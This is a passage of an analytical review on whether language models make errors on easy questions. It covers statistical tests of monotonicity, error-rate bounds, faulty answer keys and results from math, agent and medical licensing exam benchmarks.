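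The last step is to ask how often luck would produce such a large departure. The test assumes equal true rates at every level, because that is the case in which a model that satisfies weak monotonicity is most likely to fail by chance. The table applies this test to model C and to another model with the same total number of errors:

| Errors at levels 1 to 5 | Reversals | Best fit without reversals | Chance of a departure this large |
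|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 6, 4, 8, 14 (model C) | 5 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 14 | about 0.6% |
| 12, 9, 8, 10, 11 | 5 | 9.7, 9.7, 9.7, 10, 11 | about 73% |

Both models have reversals in the same five pairs of levels, but only model C's reversals are good evidence of a violation. The other model may still violate weak monotonicity, because a test of this size can miss a small violation.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

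Establishing a safe region takes many cases. Suppose a model makes no errors on 200 easy cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So with 95% confidence, we can rule out only error rates above about 1.5%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

Model A made no errors in 600 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on its error rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. Most benchmarks don't have that many easy questions, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still have an error rate that would matter in large-scale use.

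These figures are valid only if the evaluator chose the region before seeing the results. If the evaluator draws the boundary afterward, just below the easiest error, the region is certain to contain no errors, and the evaluator needs new cases to test it.

They also assume that cases are independent, which repeated runs of the same question are not. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed for 83% of the pairs of system and task. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates from the logistic fit, this would have happened for about 60%. An evaluator who runs 60 easy questions ten times each therefore has much less evidence than one who runs 600 different questions. If the repeated runs add nothing, 60 questions without an error only bound the error rate at about 5%.

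### Wrong answer keys

Noise can also come from the test. If the answer key to an easy question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have made an easy-case error. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark built from Polish exams, found such a mistake in a 2018 vocational exam on vehicle maintenance. The official answer was that a loyalty programme is limited to "insolvent" customers, when the right answer was "strategic" customers. The mistake was noticed because a language model gave the official answer a very low probability.

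Wrong answer keys distort measured error rates most on easy questions, where real errors are rare. Suppose a model gets one of 200 easy questions wrong, and four of the others have wrong keys. Its measured error rate is 2.5% instead of 0.5%. Four wrong keys among 200 hard questions would only raise a true error rate of 22.5% to about 24%. If wrong keys are concentrated among the easy questions, they can make a model appear to have a reversal when it has none.

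The measure of difficulty also affects how a faulty question appears. A wrong answer key looks like a model error on an easy case if an expert rated the question easy, but the same question looks hard if difficulty is measured by how often AI models fail. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, calls such questions "pseudo-hard". All 12 models tested failed 695 of the 23,250 questions it examined, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective.

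A wrong answer key shows up in the statistics because the models that would normally do best lose credit. In the earlier example with 100 models, 4 of the 40 that solved the hard question missed the easy one. Now suppose the easy question's key wrongly marks as correct an answer that 10 of the 20 unsuccessful models chose. If two of those 10 also solved the hard question, 38 of the 40 models that solved it appear to have missed the easy one, and H falls from 0.5 to slightly below 0.

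Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, use this trace to find faulty questions. For each pair of questions, they use the pool adjacent violators algorithm to score how well results on one predict results on the other, assuming that the relationship never changes direction. The score is negative if models that do well on one question tend to do badly on the other. Human reviewers first check the questions with low average scores across their pairs.

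On three AI benchmarks with known faulty items, the method ranked a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one 86% to 91% of the time. Ordinary correlations did almost as well, at 87% to 89%. The method doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question and a grading error, and it may flag sound items if a test measures several unrelated abilities.

If strong models missed a sound question that weaker ones got right, the results would look the same as if the answer key were wrong. Automatically deleting every flagged question could therefore remove the easy-case errors the evaluator is looking for. Someone has to read each question and work out the answer, as Vendrow and colleagues did for their cleaned "platinum" benchmarks.

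## Do most language models violate the property?

People who say that language models fail on easy cases could mean that the models violate weak monotonicity, that they have no safe region, or only that they break the Guttman pattern. Most studies test only one or two of these properties.

### The 2024 study in *Nature*

Much of the attention to easy-case errors comes from the paper by Zhou and colleagues. They tested three families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-weight family BLOOM. The newest models, including GPT-4, dated from 2023. The study used five kinds of task, each with its own measure of human difficulty:

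| Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Number of letters |
| Geography questions | How little known the city in the answer is |
| Science questions | How hard people expect the question to be |
| Transforming text and data | Amount of text and of change required |

The researchers also surveyed people to check that these measures matched their sense of what is difficult.

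The models generally did better on questions that were easier for people. This is roughly what weak monotonicity requires, although an overall trend can hide small reversals. But the study found no safe region, even for the largest and most heavily trained models.

Later models could have made easy questions safe by declining to answer, but they gave plausible wrong answers more often than early models, which often avoided answering.

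Easy questions could also be safe if people caught the models' errors. To test this, the researchers showed people questions with the models' answers and asked them to judge each answer as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. Very few parts of the difficulty range counted as safe, meaning that people rarely made this mistake there. On hard questions, they often overlooked errors.

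The study therefore found that weak monotonicity roughly held, but it found no safe region. Its models are now several generations old, so later tests are needed to check whether either finding still holds.

### Weak monotonicity

The clearest support for weak monotonicity comes from competition mathematics. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-MATH*, tested 15 models on 4,428 problems, using difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Where the site had no rating for a competition, GPT-4o estimated one from rated examples. The researchers then grouped the problems into four tiers. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models:

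| Model | Tier 1 (easiest) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 82.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 25.0% | 21.8% | 15.8% |
| NuminaMath-72B | 65.6% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 53.1% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 11.9% |

All 15 models did far better on the easiest tier than on the hardest. To measure the trend, Gao and colleagues added up the drops in accuracy from each tier to the next, capping how much each drop could count, and subtracted twice the size of any rise. Every model had a positive score, which they take to mean that accuracy declines with difficulty overall.

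A model can have a positive score and still do better on a harder tier than on an easier one. Mathstral-7B, for example, does 4.4 percentage points better on tier 3 than on tier 2. Five of the 15 models have a reversal like this between neighbouring tiers, and Mathstral's is the largest. In four of the five, the reversal is between tiers 2 and 3, which suggests a shared cause, such as misrated problems, rather than a separate weakness in each model. The other ten models, including o1-mini and GPT-4o, have no reversals.

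More recent models show the same trend on a very different kind of task. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHarness*, tested AI agents on 600 computer tasks in which the agent receives conflicting information. For example, another agent might report that a software update succeeded, based on old data, while a live dashboard shows that the system is failing. The agent has to find out which is right and repair the system. The benchmark ranks difficulty by the number of steps in a reference solution. These are the shares of tasks that five models completed at their high reasoning setting:

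| Model | Easy (up to 9 steps) | Middle (10–11 steps) | Hard (12 or more steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.2% | 28.1% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.2% | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.4% | 24.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.1% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

All five satisfy weak monotonicity on this measure. The three Claude models also do so at their low and medium reasoning settings.

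However, the result depends partly on the scoring. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every required check, and a longer task may offer more chances to miss one. Lai and colleagues also report the average share of checks passed. On that measure, GPT-6 Astra did better on middle tasks (70.1%) than on easy ones (68.9%), as did six of the nine combinations of Claude model and reasoning setting. These reversals are at most 1.8 points, and each average has a standard error of about 2 points, so they could all be noise. On both measures, the models did clearly worse on the hard tasks.

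The main evidence on the other side comes from a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) labels the questions by the reasoning they require. Easy questions ask for one fact from a passage, medium ones involve several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones draw on several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell at each step from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. If difficulty made no difference and the models were independent, about two would show this pattern by chance.

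One model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, did better on harder questions, getting 79.4% of the easy ones, 85.2% of the medium ones and 90.6% of the hard ones right. The gap between easy and hard would be significant at the usual 5% level if this were the only model tested, but it is the most extreme result among twelve models, so it is weaker evidence than that test suggests.

On average, the twelve models answered 80.1% of easy questions, 80.2% of medium ones and 80.1% of hard ones correctly, so as a group they behaved like model B from the first section.

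Pall blames the difficulty labels rather than the models. The hard questions often state the relevant facts explicitly, while the medium ones can depend on a single qualifying phrase. This is plausible, but it would be circular to blame the labels whenever models' errors don't match them. Testing whether people find the hard questions harder would settle it. The study had one person without a finance background answer 60 questions, and they got 80% right. But all 60 were medium or hard, so we can't tell from this whether people find the easy ones easy.

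The software that produced the results by difficulty can also reject correct answers, because it compares each answer with a reference answer that may be worded differently. A separate language model, used as a judge, accepted 93 of the 99 answers that the software had marked wrong for one DeepSeek model on three of the four question types. The judge was small and made mistakes too, so the true number is uncertain, but some of the apparent errors on easy questions were probably differences in wording. The problem also affects the models that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the three models whose accuracy declines in order, and Pall attributes its decline to the scoring.

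The benchmark therefore gives little evidence for or against weak monotonicity. It does show that the number of reasoning steps can be useless for predicting where models will err.

### A safe region

Testing for a safe region requires easy questions with reliable answer keys. The "platinum" benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned by hand come closest to providing these. They gave every question to several language models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions, including one that described ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

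They then tested 24 versions of language models. Six of the fifteen benchmarks cover mathematics, from one-step sums to high-school problems:

| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong answers, all models combined | Models with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step problems) | 150 | 0.17% | 19 of 24 |
| SingleEq (problems with one equation) | 100 | 0.08% | 22 of 24 |
| MultiArith (problems with several steps) | 171 | 0.22% | 16 of 24 |
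| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 273 | 1.6% | 2 of 24 |
| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 274 | 1.9% | 0 of 24 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 268 | 7.3% | 0 of 24 |

The first three rows look much like a safe region. The models gave only 17 wrong answers out of about 10,100, and eleven models made no errors on the 421 questions. For each of those eleven, we can rule out an error rate above about 0.7% with 95% confidence. This would be enough for an evaluator who accepts one error in 100, but we can't establish from it that the rate is below one in 1,000.

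Models start making mistakes at a low level of difficulty. Only o1 at its highest reasoning setting and an experimental Gemini model got every SVAMP question right, and every model missed at least one question in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 2 and o1-mini are good models, but each missed even a one-step problem.

Models trained to reason at length before answering had already reduced these errors considerably, but mostly on the harder questions. On the high-school problems, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 22 errors and o1 at its highest setting made 1. On GSM8K, they made 4 and 2. The improvement was less consistent outside mathematics. On 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to, like the one about coffee and a pen, GPT-4o made 10 errors and o1 made 5. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, missed 3.

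A safe region in one subject is also weak evidence of a safe region in another. OpenAI's o3-mini made 6 errors on the 1,236 mathematics questions but 35 on a set of 164 reading-comprehension questions.

Some of the errors on easy cases were highly repeatable. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a few models gave the wrong answer when asked which of two events happened second, so they generated more questions of this form. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event instead more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out which event came first and then gave that event as its answer.

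Another pattern appeared in division problems. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then added an extra bus because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Other models had no trouble with the question about events, so one model may fail on problems that another answers reliably.

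These results are from early 2025, and newer models may well have larger safe regions in arithmetic and reading. The 2026 results show no sign of a safe region for agents. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the CLASHarness table, failed almost two thirds of the tasks labelled easy. But the label only means that the reference solution is short, so these may not be easy-case errors. Working out which of two conflicting reports to believe could be difficult for a person too.

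The failures at the end of the tasks look more like easy-case errors. Lai and colleagues found that even frontier models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, such as releasing a lock on a shared file or handing the work to another agent. These steps seem easy for a competent colleague who has already solved the main problem, although people forget them too.

### The Guttman pattern

For the Guttman pattern, the useful question is how often a model breaks it when we can be sure which of two items is harder. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ConsisEval to measure this, in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*

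ConsisEval has 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The easy question in each pair comes from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 drafted harder versions, and people chose the best one and corrected it where necessary. The harder question must require everything the easy one does, plus something more. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that every bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

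This gives a more reliable ranking of difficulty than grade levels or expert ratings, because anyone who can solve the harder question has the knowledge needed for the easier one.

The main measure is the consistency score (CS), the chance of solving the easy question given success on the harder one:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

Here P(aᵢ) is the model's chance of solving the easy question in pair i, P(bᵢ) is its chance of solving the harder one, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. Yang and colleagues estimated these chances by asking the model each question repeatedly.

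Suppose a model has these chances on two pairs:

| Pair | Easy question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |

Its score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 82%. If we swap 0.9 and 0.5, the figures for the easy questions, the model's accuracy stays the same but its score falls to 58%, because it now does worse on the easy question where it is more likely to solve the harder one.

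GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score of the 19 models, at 92.2%, followed by Llama 3 70B at 91.9% and Claude 3 Opus at 91.8%. The lowest score was 51.0%. Even GPT-4 Turbo failed the easy question about 8% of the time when it could solve the harder one. More accurate models were generally more consistent, with some exceptions. For example, Claude 3 Opus was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics but slightly less consistent.

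However, a high score doesn't show that a model's errors are orderly. A model that fails 5% of all questions completely at random would score 95%, higher than GPT-4 Turbo. To see whether success on the harder question tells us anything, we have to compare the consistency score with the model's ordinary accuracy on easy questions. These are the results for programming:

| Model | Harder questions solved | Easy questions solved | Easy questions solved, given success on the harder one |
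|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.7% | 34.5% | 74.7% |

Llama 2 70B has a 34.5% chance of solving the easy question, which rises to 74.7% when it has solved the harder one. For GPT-4 Turbo, the chance rises only from 85.5% to 88.1%. We calculate that when Llama 2 70B fails the easy question, it still solves the harder one about 8% of the time, compared with about 66% for GPT-4 Turbo. Much of that difference arises because GPT-4 Turbo solves more of the harder questions. But a user who sees GPT-4 Turbo fail an easy programming question still can't infer that it will fail the harder version too.

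Yang and colleagues adjust for accuracy with a relative consistency score, which shows where a model's consistency score falls between estimates of the lowest and highest scores possible for a model of similar accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo in programming, these limits are 85.5% and 93.0%, so its score of 88.1% is about 35% of the way up the range. Llama 2 70B has a much lower consistency score but is about 82% of the way up its own range. A weaker model can thus be more consistent for its level of accuracy than a stronger one, while still failing far more of the easy questions.

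The paper didn't test people. It assumes that a person would score 100% apart from careless mistakes, but those mistakes would lower a person's actual score. The easy questions were also public, which could have inflated the models' scores if they had seen those questions in training.

Training can change consistency. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B further training (fine-tuning) on 2,500 school mathematics problems, varying the share of hard problems, which were those that needed many steps. Both the consistency score and the relative score generally rose with that share, though a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did best of those they tried, better than hard problems alone. Hard examples in the prompt also helped more than easy ones. This suggests that developers can reduce inconsistency without focusing on easy questions, but the experiment used one small model and one kind of problem.

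ConsisEval also provides a two-level test of weak monotonicity. All 19 models were more accurate on the easy questions than on the harder ones in all three subjects. The test favours this result because each harder question contains all the difficulty of the easy one.

### Does "most models violate it" hold?

The present evidence does not support the claim that most language models violate weak monotonicity. Most models in these tests did worse as difficulty rose, and most of the reversals were small or occurred on questions with doubtful labels. The six models with flat results on Putnam problems do not violate the property either.

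The claim is much closer to the truth if it means that models lack a safe region. In the platinum tests, no model had perfect results in all three of arithmetic, ordinary word problems and pronouns. How far this is still true depends on the subject and on the error rate an evaluator will accept. If the claim means that models don't fit the Guttman pattern, it is true of practically every model, but it would also be true of most people.

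Tests of weak monotonicity can also miss serious failures, because each difficulty level mixes many kinds of question. Suppose 1% of the easiest questions in a test ask which of two events happened second. A model that gets 85% of these wrong and everything else at that level right has an error rate of 0.85% at that level. If its error rate is 2% at the next level and rises with each level after that, it satisfies weak monotonicity. But a user who asks it which of two events happened second will usually get a wrong answer.

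## What do medical tests show?

Medical exams allow a more direct test of errors on easy cases than most benchmarks do. Exam boards and study platforms often record how many people got each question right, so evaluators can rank questions by how hard people find them, without counting reasoning steps or relying on the models' own failures.

### Error rates by difficulty

In the larger studies, models err more often on the questions that people find harder. Kirchberger (2026), in *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, gave two fast models all 316 questions from the autumn 2024 sitting of the M2, Germany's second medical licensing exam. The study platform AMBOSS rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how well its users answer it. GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got 98.9% of the level 1 questions right, but 78.1% and 81.3% of the level 5 questions,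 respectively.

The percentages are consistent with one error in about 90 questions at the easiest level, and with seven and six errors in 32 questions at the hardest. One error in 90 is a good result, but the true error rate at that level could be as high as about 5%.

In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in accuracy as difficulty rose, using 702 text-only questions. OpenAI's o3 answered about 97.9% of questions correctly at the easiest of five levels and 85.7% at the hardest. GPT-4, the oldest model in the study, trailed o3 by more than 20 percentage points at every level, so it missed over a fifth of the easiest questions. Models have become more reliable on easy questions, though o3 still missed about one in 50.

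The most detailed counts come from Japan. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested four reasoning models in August 2025 on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 national medical exams. At least 90% of medical students got the easy questions right, 70–89% got the moderate ones right, and fewer than 70% got the difficult ones right. The table shows the models' errors:

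| Model | Easy (437 questions) | Moderate (223) | Difficult (133) | Share of the model's errors that were on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 (2.5%) | 8 (3.6%) | 10 (7.5%) | 38% |
| Grok-4 | 8 (1.8%) | 14 (6.3%) | 13 (9.8%) | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 (1.8%) | 6 (2.7%) | 17 (12.8%) | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (1.6%) | 6 (2.7%) | 9 (6.8%) | 32% |

All four models satisfy weak monotonicity on these counts. On the 2025 exam alone, GPT-5 and Grok-4 did better on difficult questions than on moderate ones, but only slightly. GPT-5 missed 5 of 100 moderate questions and 3 of 62 difficult ones, and Grok-4 missed 8 moderate questions and 4 difficult ones.

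No model got every easy question right. Easy questions had the lowest error rate, but they accounted for 34 of the 117 errors because they made up more than half of the questions. Some of these errors may have been on questions that weren't entirely easy, since up to 10% of students also missed each one. A model that misses 2% of easy questions may be doing as well as the students.

Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy come closest to showing a level of difficulty at which models don't fail. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models in a total of 12 configurations, which differed in their prompts and, for GPT-5.2, in reasoning effort. They ranked 828 questions by how many candidates got them right. No configuration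 made an error on the easiest tenth of the questions, but 28% of the answers to the hardest tenth were wrong.

A perfect score on about 83 questions only rules out error rates above about 3.6% for any one configuration. Combining the 12 configurations adds less evidence than 12 independent tests would, because they come from only four models and answered the same questions.

### Two studies in which people did better on easy cases

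Two smaller studies report that people beat AI models on easy cases. The first, *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), compared how well Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from a photograph and a short case history. Biopsies supplied the correct diagnoses. Two senior clinicians rated the difficulty of each case before seeing any results.

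The researchers tried three prompts. The first asked for diagnoses directly, the second told the model to reason step by step, and the third told it to criticise its provisional answer. These are the shares of cases in which the first-choice diagnosis was right:

| Cases | Specialists | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Self-criticism prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (84) | 89% | 43% | 68% | 57% |
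| Medium (108) | 75% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Hard (108) | 25% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

In Hassanein and colleagues' counts, the model did better on medium cases than on easy ones with the direct and self-criticism prompts, which contradicts their statement that accuracy declined with difficulty for every method. On easy cases, the right diagnosis was among the model's top three 89% to 100% of the time, so the model often listed it but ranked it too low.

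The direct prompt's reversal may not be strong evidence of a violation, because the counts don't appear to come from 300 separate lesions. At the two harder levels, every number of correct diagnoses is a multiple of nine. The statistical comparison of the direct and step-by-step prompts also lists only six cases where only one was right, but their totals differ by 21 correct diagnoses, which would require at least 21 such cases.

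Both oddities could be explained if the data contained about 33 distinct cases, each counted about nine times. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the paper describes 300 separate lesions. If the inference is right, the model solved about four of nine easy cases and eight of twelve medium ones with the direct prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specialists' lead on easy cases would also be based on only a few lesions.

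In the second study, published in *Education Research*, Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave three AI systems 53 multiple-choice questions from a postgraduate course on multiple sclerosis. They compared the results with those of 28 students, most of them neurologists or neurologists in training. One system was GPT-4o, and the other two could look up medical literature. The students averaged 96% on the easy questions, while the AI systems scored between 82% and 91%. On the hard questions, the students averaged 24%, and each AI system correctly answered most of the ones it attempted.

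There were only five hard questions. More importantly, the comparison is circular because a question counted as easy if at least 80% of these same students got it right. An AI system with the same overall accuracy as the students but different errors would automatically look worse than them on easy questions and better on hard ones.

GPT-4o is a good example because its overall accuracy (81%) was almost the same as the students' (82%). If its errors were unrelated to what the students found difficult, we would expect it to solve about 27 of the 33 easy questions, 12 of the 15 medium ones and 4 of the 5 hard ones. It solved 27, 13 and 3. GPT-4o therefore looks much like model B, with errors spread evenly across the levels, though with so few questions we can't rule out a moderate trend in either direction. A fairer comparison would use one group of students to set the difficulty levels and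 another to compare with the models.

### Where the remaining errors fall

The largest study, *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model can be right 98% or 99% of the time and still miss questions that are not among the hardest. It used 7,485 questions from 24 official exams held between 2019 and 2024. Half of the exams were M1, which students take after their second year, and half were M2, which they take after their fifth. The exam institute restricts access to the questions, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 99.3% of the M1 questions and 98.4% of the M2 questions right.

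The researchers classed a question as hard for people if no more than 30% of students got it right. From their accuracy figures for text-only questions, we can work out how many errors three leading models made on these questions and on all the others:

| Model | Errors on the 325 hard questions | Errors on the other 6,146 questions | Share of errors outside the hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (1.8%) | 43 (0.7%) | 88% |
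| GPT-5.4 | 9 (2.8%) | 71 (1.2%) | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (3.7%) | 72 (1.2%) | 86% |

All three models were wrong at least twice as often on the hard questions. But these made up only 5% of the test, so nearly nine in ten errors were on other questions. Someone who checked only the questions that most students miss would overlook most of a model's mistakes.

Cirkel and colleagues also looked at the 416 text questions that at least two of the leading models missed. Students found these only somewhat harder than average, getting 56% right on the M1 and 63% on the M2, compared with 71% and 75% for all text questions. Only 52 of the 416 were also in the group that was hard for people, about twice as many as chance would produce. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.32 on the M1 and 0.33 on the M2.

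These low correlations are partly a ceiling effect, as on the US licensing exam. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether this effect could explain the correlation of 0.40 in the Spanish exams. They simulated models with higher ability than the candidates (a higher θ in the Rasch model) but kept the difficulty of each question (β) the same. They set θ so that the simulated models' average accuracy matched that of the real models.

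The average correlation in the simulations was 0.63, and none of the 2,000 runs produced one as low as 0.40. The simulated models all solved about 51 questions that most candidates missed, while the real models all solved 147 such questions. The real models therefore didn't behave like candidates who were simply better at everything. The simulation tested only a uniform advantage, so it doesn't rule out every explanation based on a single order of difficulty.

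Doctors don't always find the same questions hard either. In *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave ten doctors and four models from 2023 the same 87 questions. Agreement was low between most pairs of doctors and between doctors and models. Pairs with similar scores agreed more, whether they were people or models. A model's disagreement with one doctor is therefore weak evidence that its errors are unlike a person's.

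When models err, they tend to choose the same wrong options as people. In the orthopaedic study, 61% of wrong answers matched the wrong option most popular with human users. In the Spanish exams, the figure was 64%, about what we would expect if models chose among the wrong options in proportion to their popularity with candidates. The models' wrong answers may therefore look much like human mistakes, even on questions that few people miss.

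Cirkel and colleagues found some clues about which questions are hard only for models. They asked five language models to compare samples of these questions with samples that were hard only for people, without telling them how the samples differed. For the M2, the models' descriptions broadly agreed that the questions hard only for models were about choosing the appropriate next step in a realistic situation, sometimes with legal or ethical aspects, while those hard only for people tested recognition of specific patterns and recall of narrow facts.

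No person checked these descriptions. The original prompt also didn't mention that the exam was German, which may have hurt the models on questions about German rules. But Liu and colleagues had a physician and a medical student review the errors on the Japanese exam, and they also found that models had difficulty deciding what to do first in complex clinical situations.

### Images

Images cause a much clearer departure from human difficulty. The table compares accuracy on the German exams' image questions with accuracy on the text questions that at least 70% of students missed:

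| Questions | Students | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, hardest text questions | 22.1% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| M1, image questions | 64.3% | 97.3% | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| M2, hardest text questions | 19.4% | 98.0% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| M2, image questions | 70.7% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 90.7% |

Students did about three times as well on the image questions as on the hardest text questions, while all three models did worse on the image questions. Gemini's gap on the M1 could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than one in six image questions and only one in 32 of the hardest text questions. These results show that a model can have more trouble with a group of questions that people find much easier. They don't show that a model violates weak monotonicity within either kind of question, because they only compare one kind with the other.

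Overall accuracy does not show this weakness on image questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 96.9% of all M1 questions correctly, but image questions accounted for 79% of its errors despite making up only 14% of the exam.

A medical imaging model can perform well on average but badly on a particular group of cases, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, a common treatment for the condition, even though a missed diagnosis matters most for patients who haven't been treated.

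Grouping cases by difficulty won't necessarily reveal such a weakness, just as it won't necessarily reveal the one with questions about which of two events happened second. Image questions are easy to identify and score separately. A problem with untreated patients is harder to find, because someone first has to suspect that treatment matters and then label each X-ray by whether the patient had been treated.

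The Japanese study suggests that some image errors are basic. Three of the four models did significantly worse on image questions than on text questions, and many of their mistakes on X-rays and CT scans came from confusing left and right. Medical students learn early that these images usually show the patient's left side on the right.

### Would a second model catch the errors?

Kirchberger tried to reduce errors on the German M2 with a two-step "rescue" protocol. Whenever a fast model answered a question incorrectly, a slower reasoning model from the same company attempted it. The fast models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Instant, each made 27 errors, for an accuracy of 91.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 9 of Flash's errors, which raised accuracy to 94.3%, and GPT-5 Thinking corrected 13 of Instant's, which raised it to 95.6%.

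These figures overstate what the protocol could achieve in practice, because it uses the answer key to decide when to call the second model. A doctor would have to work out which answers were wrong, which is the hardest part of the problem. The second model also could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, since it was called only when the first model was wrong. The final accuracy is therefore the share of questions that at least one of the two models answered correctly, which is an upper limit for any method of choosing between their answers.

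Even with this advantage, errors were more common on harder questions. For the GPT-5 pair, the odds of a correct answer fell by 45% with each step up the five-point difficulty scale.

A realistic protocol would need a visible sign that an answer may be wrong, such as disagreement between models. In Kirchberger's results, GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 16 of the same questions, and each missed another 11 that the other got right. Comparing their answers could have flagged each model's 11 separate errors. The 16 shared errors would be harder to catch, and most of them weren't on the hardest questions, since nine had a difficulty rating of 3 or lower.

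Models can also give the same wrong answer. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models got 97.7% right, and all 23 errors came from 12 questions. Five of those questions had more than one error, and on each of the five, all the wrong answers were the same.

One of the two most frequently missed questions was the seemingly easy "What is the smallest human chromosome?" In five of ten attempts, the models answered 22 instead of 21. Older teaching treats chromosome 22 as the smallest, but sequencing has shown that 21 has fewer base pairs. The study didn't test people, so we don't know how many geneticists would make the same mistake. Few people would call the other question easy, because it required a multi-step calculation of the risk that a woman carries a genetic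 disease.

### From exam questions to patients

An exam question gives the model a tidy description of the case and a list of options that includes the right answer. Real patients may leave out important symptoms or mention irrelevant ones, and a doctor has to decide what to ask. Inojosa and colleagues removed the answer options from 21 of their questions about multiple sclerosis. GPT-4o answered 67% of these accurately, compared with 81% of the full multiple-choice set. The two sets differ, so the missing options may not explain the whole gap.

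A correct answer to an image question doesn't show that the model can interpret the image. García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave models the nursing and pharmacy exams without any of the images. The models still got 71% right on the 24 image questions that had data on candidates' answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Cirkel and colleagues suggest that clues in the text may explain why most models lost less accuracy on image questions in the M2, which often includes a detailed case history, than in the M1, but they didn't test this. A doctor reading a scan usually has less help from the surrounding text.

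Exam difficulty may not match clinical difficulty either. A question is easy in these studies if most students or candidates choose the right option. The same condition might be hard to diagnose in a clinic because its symptoms develop over several weeks or another illness masks them. The German exams don't test whether a model can follow a patient's changing condition or whether its advice improves outcomes. A low error rate on easy exam questions therefore doesn't show that a model can be trusted with routine patients.

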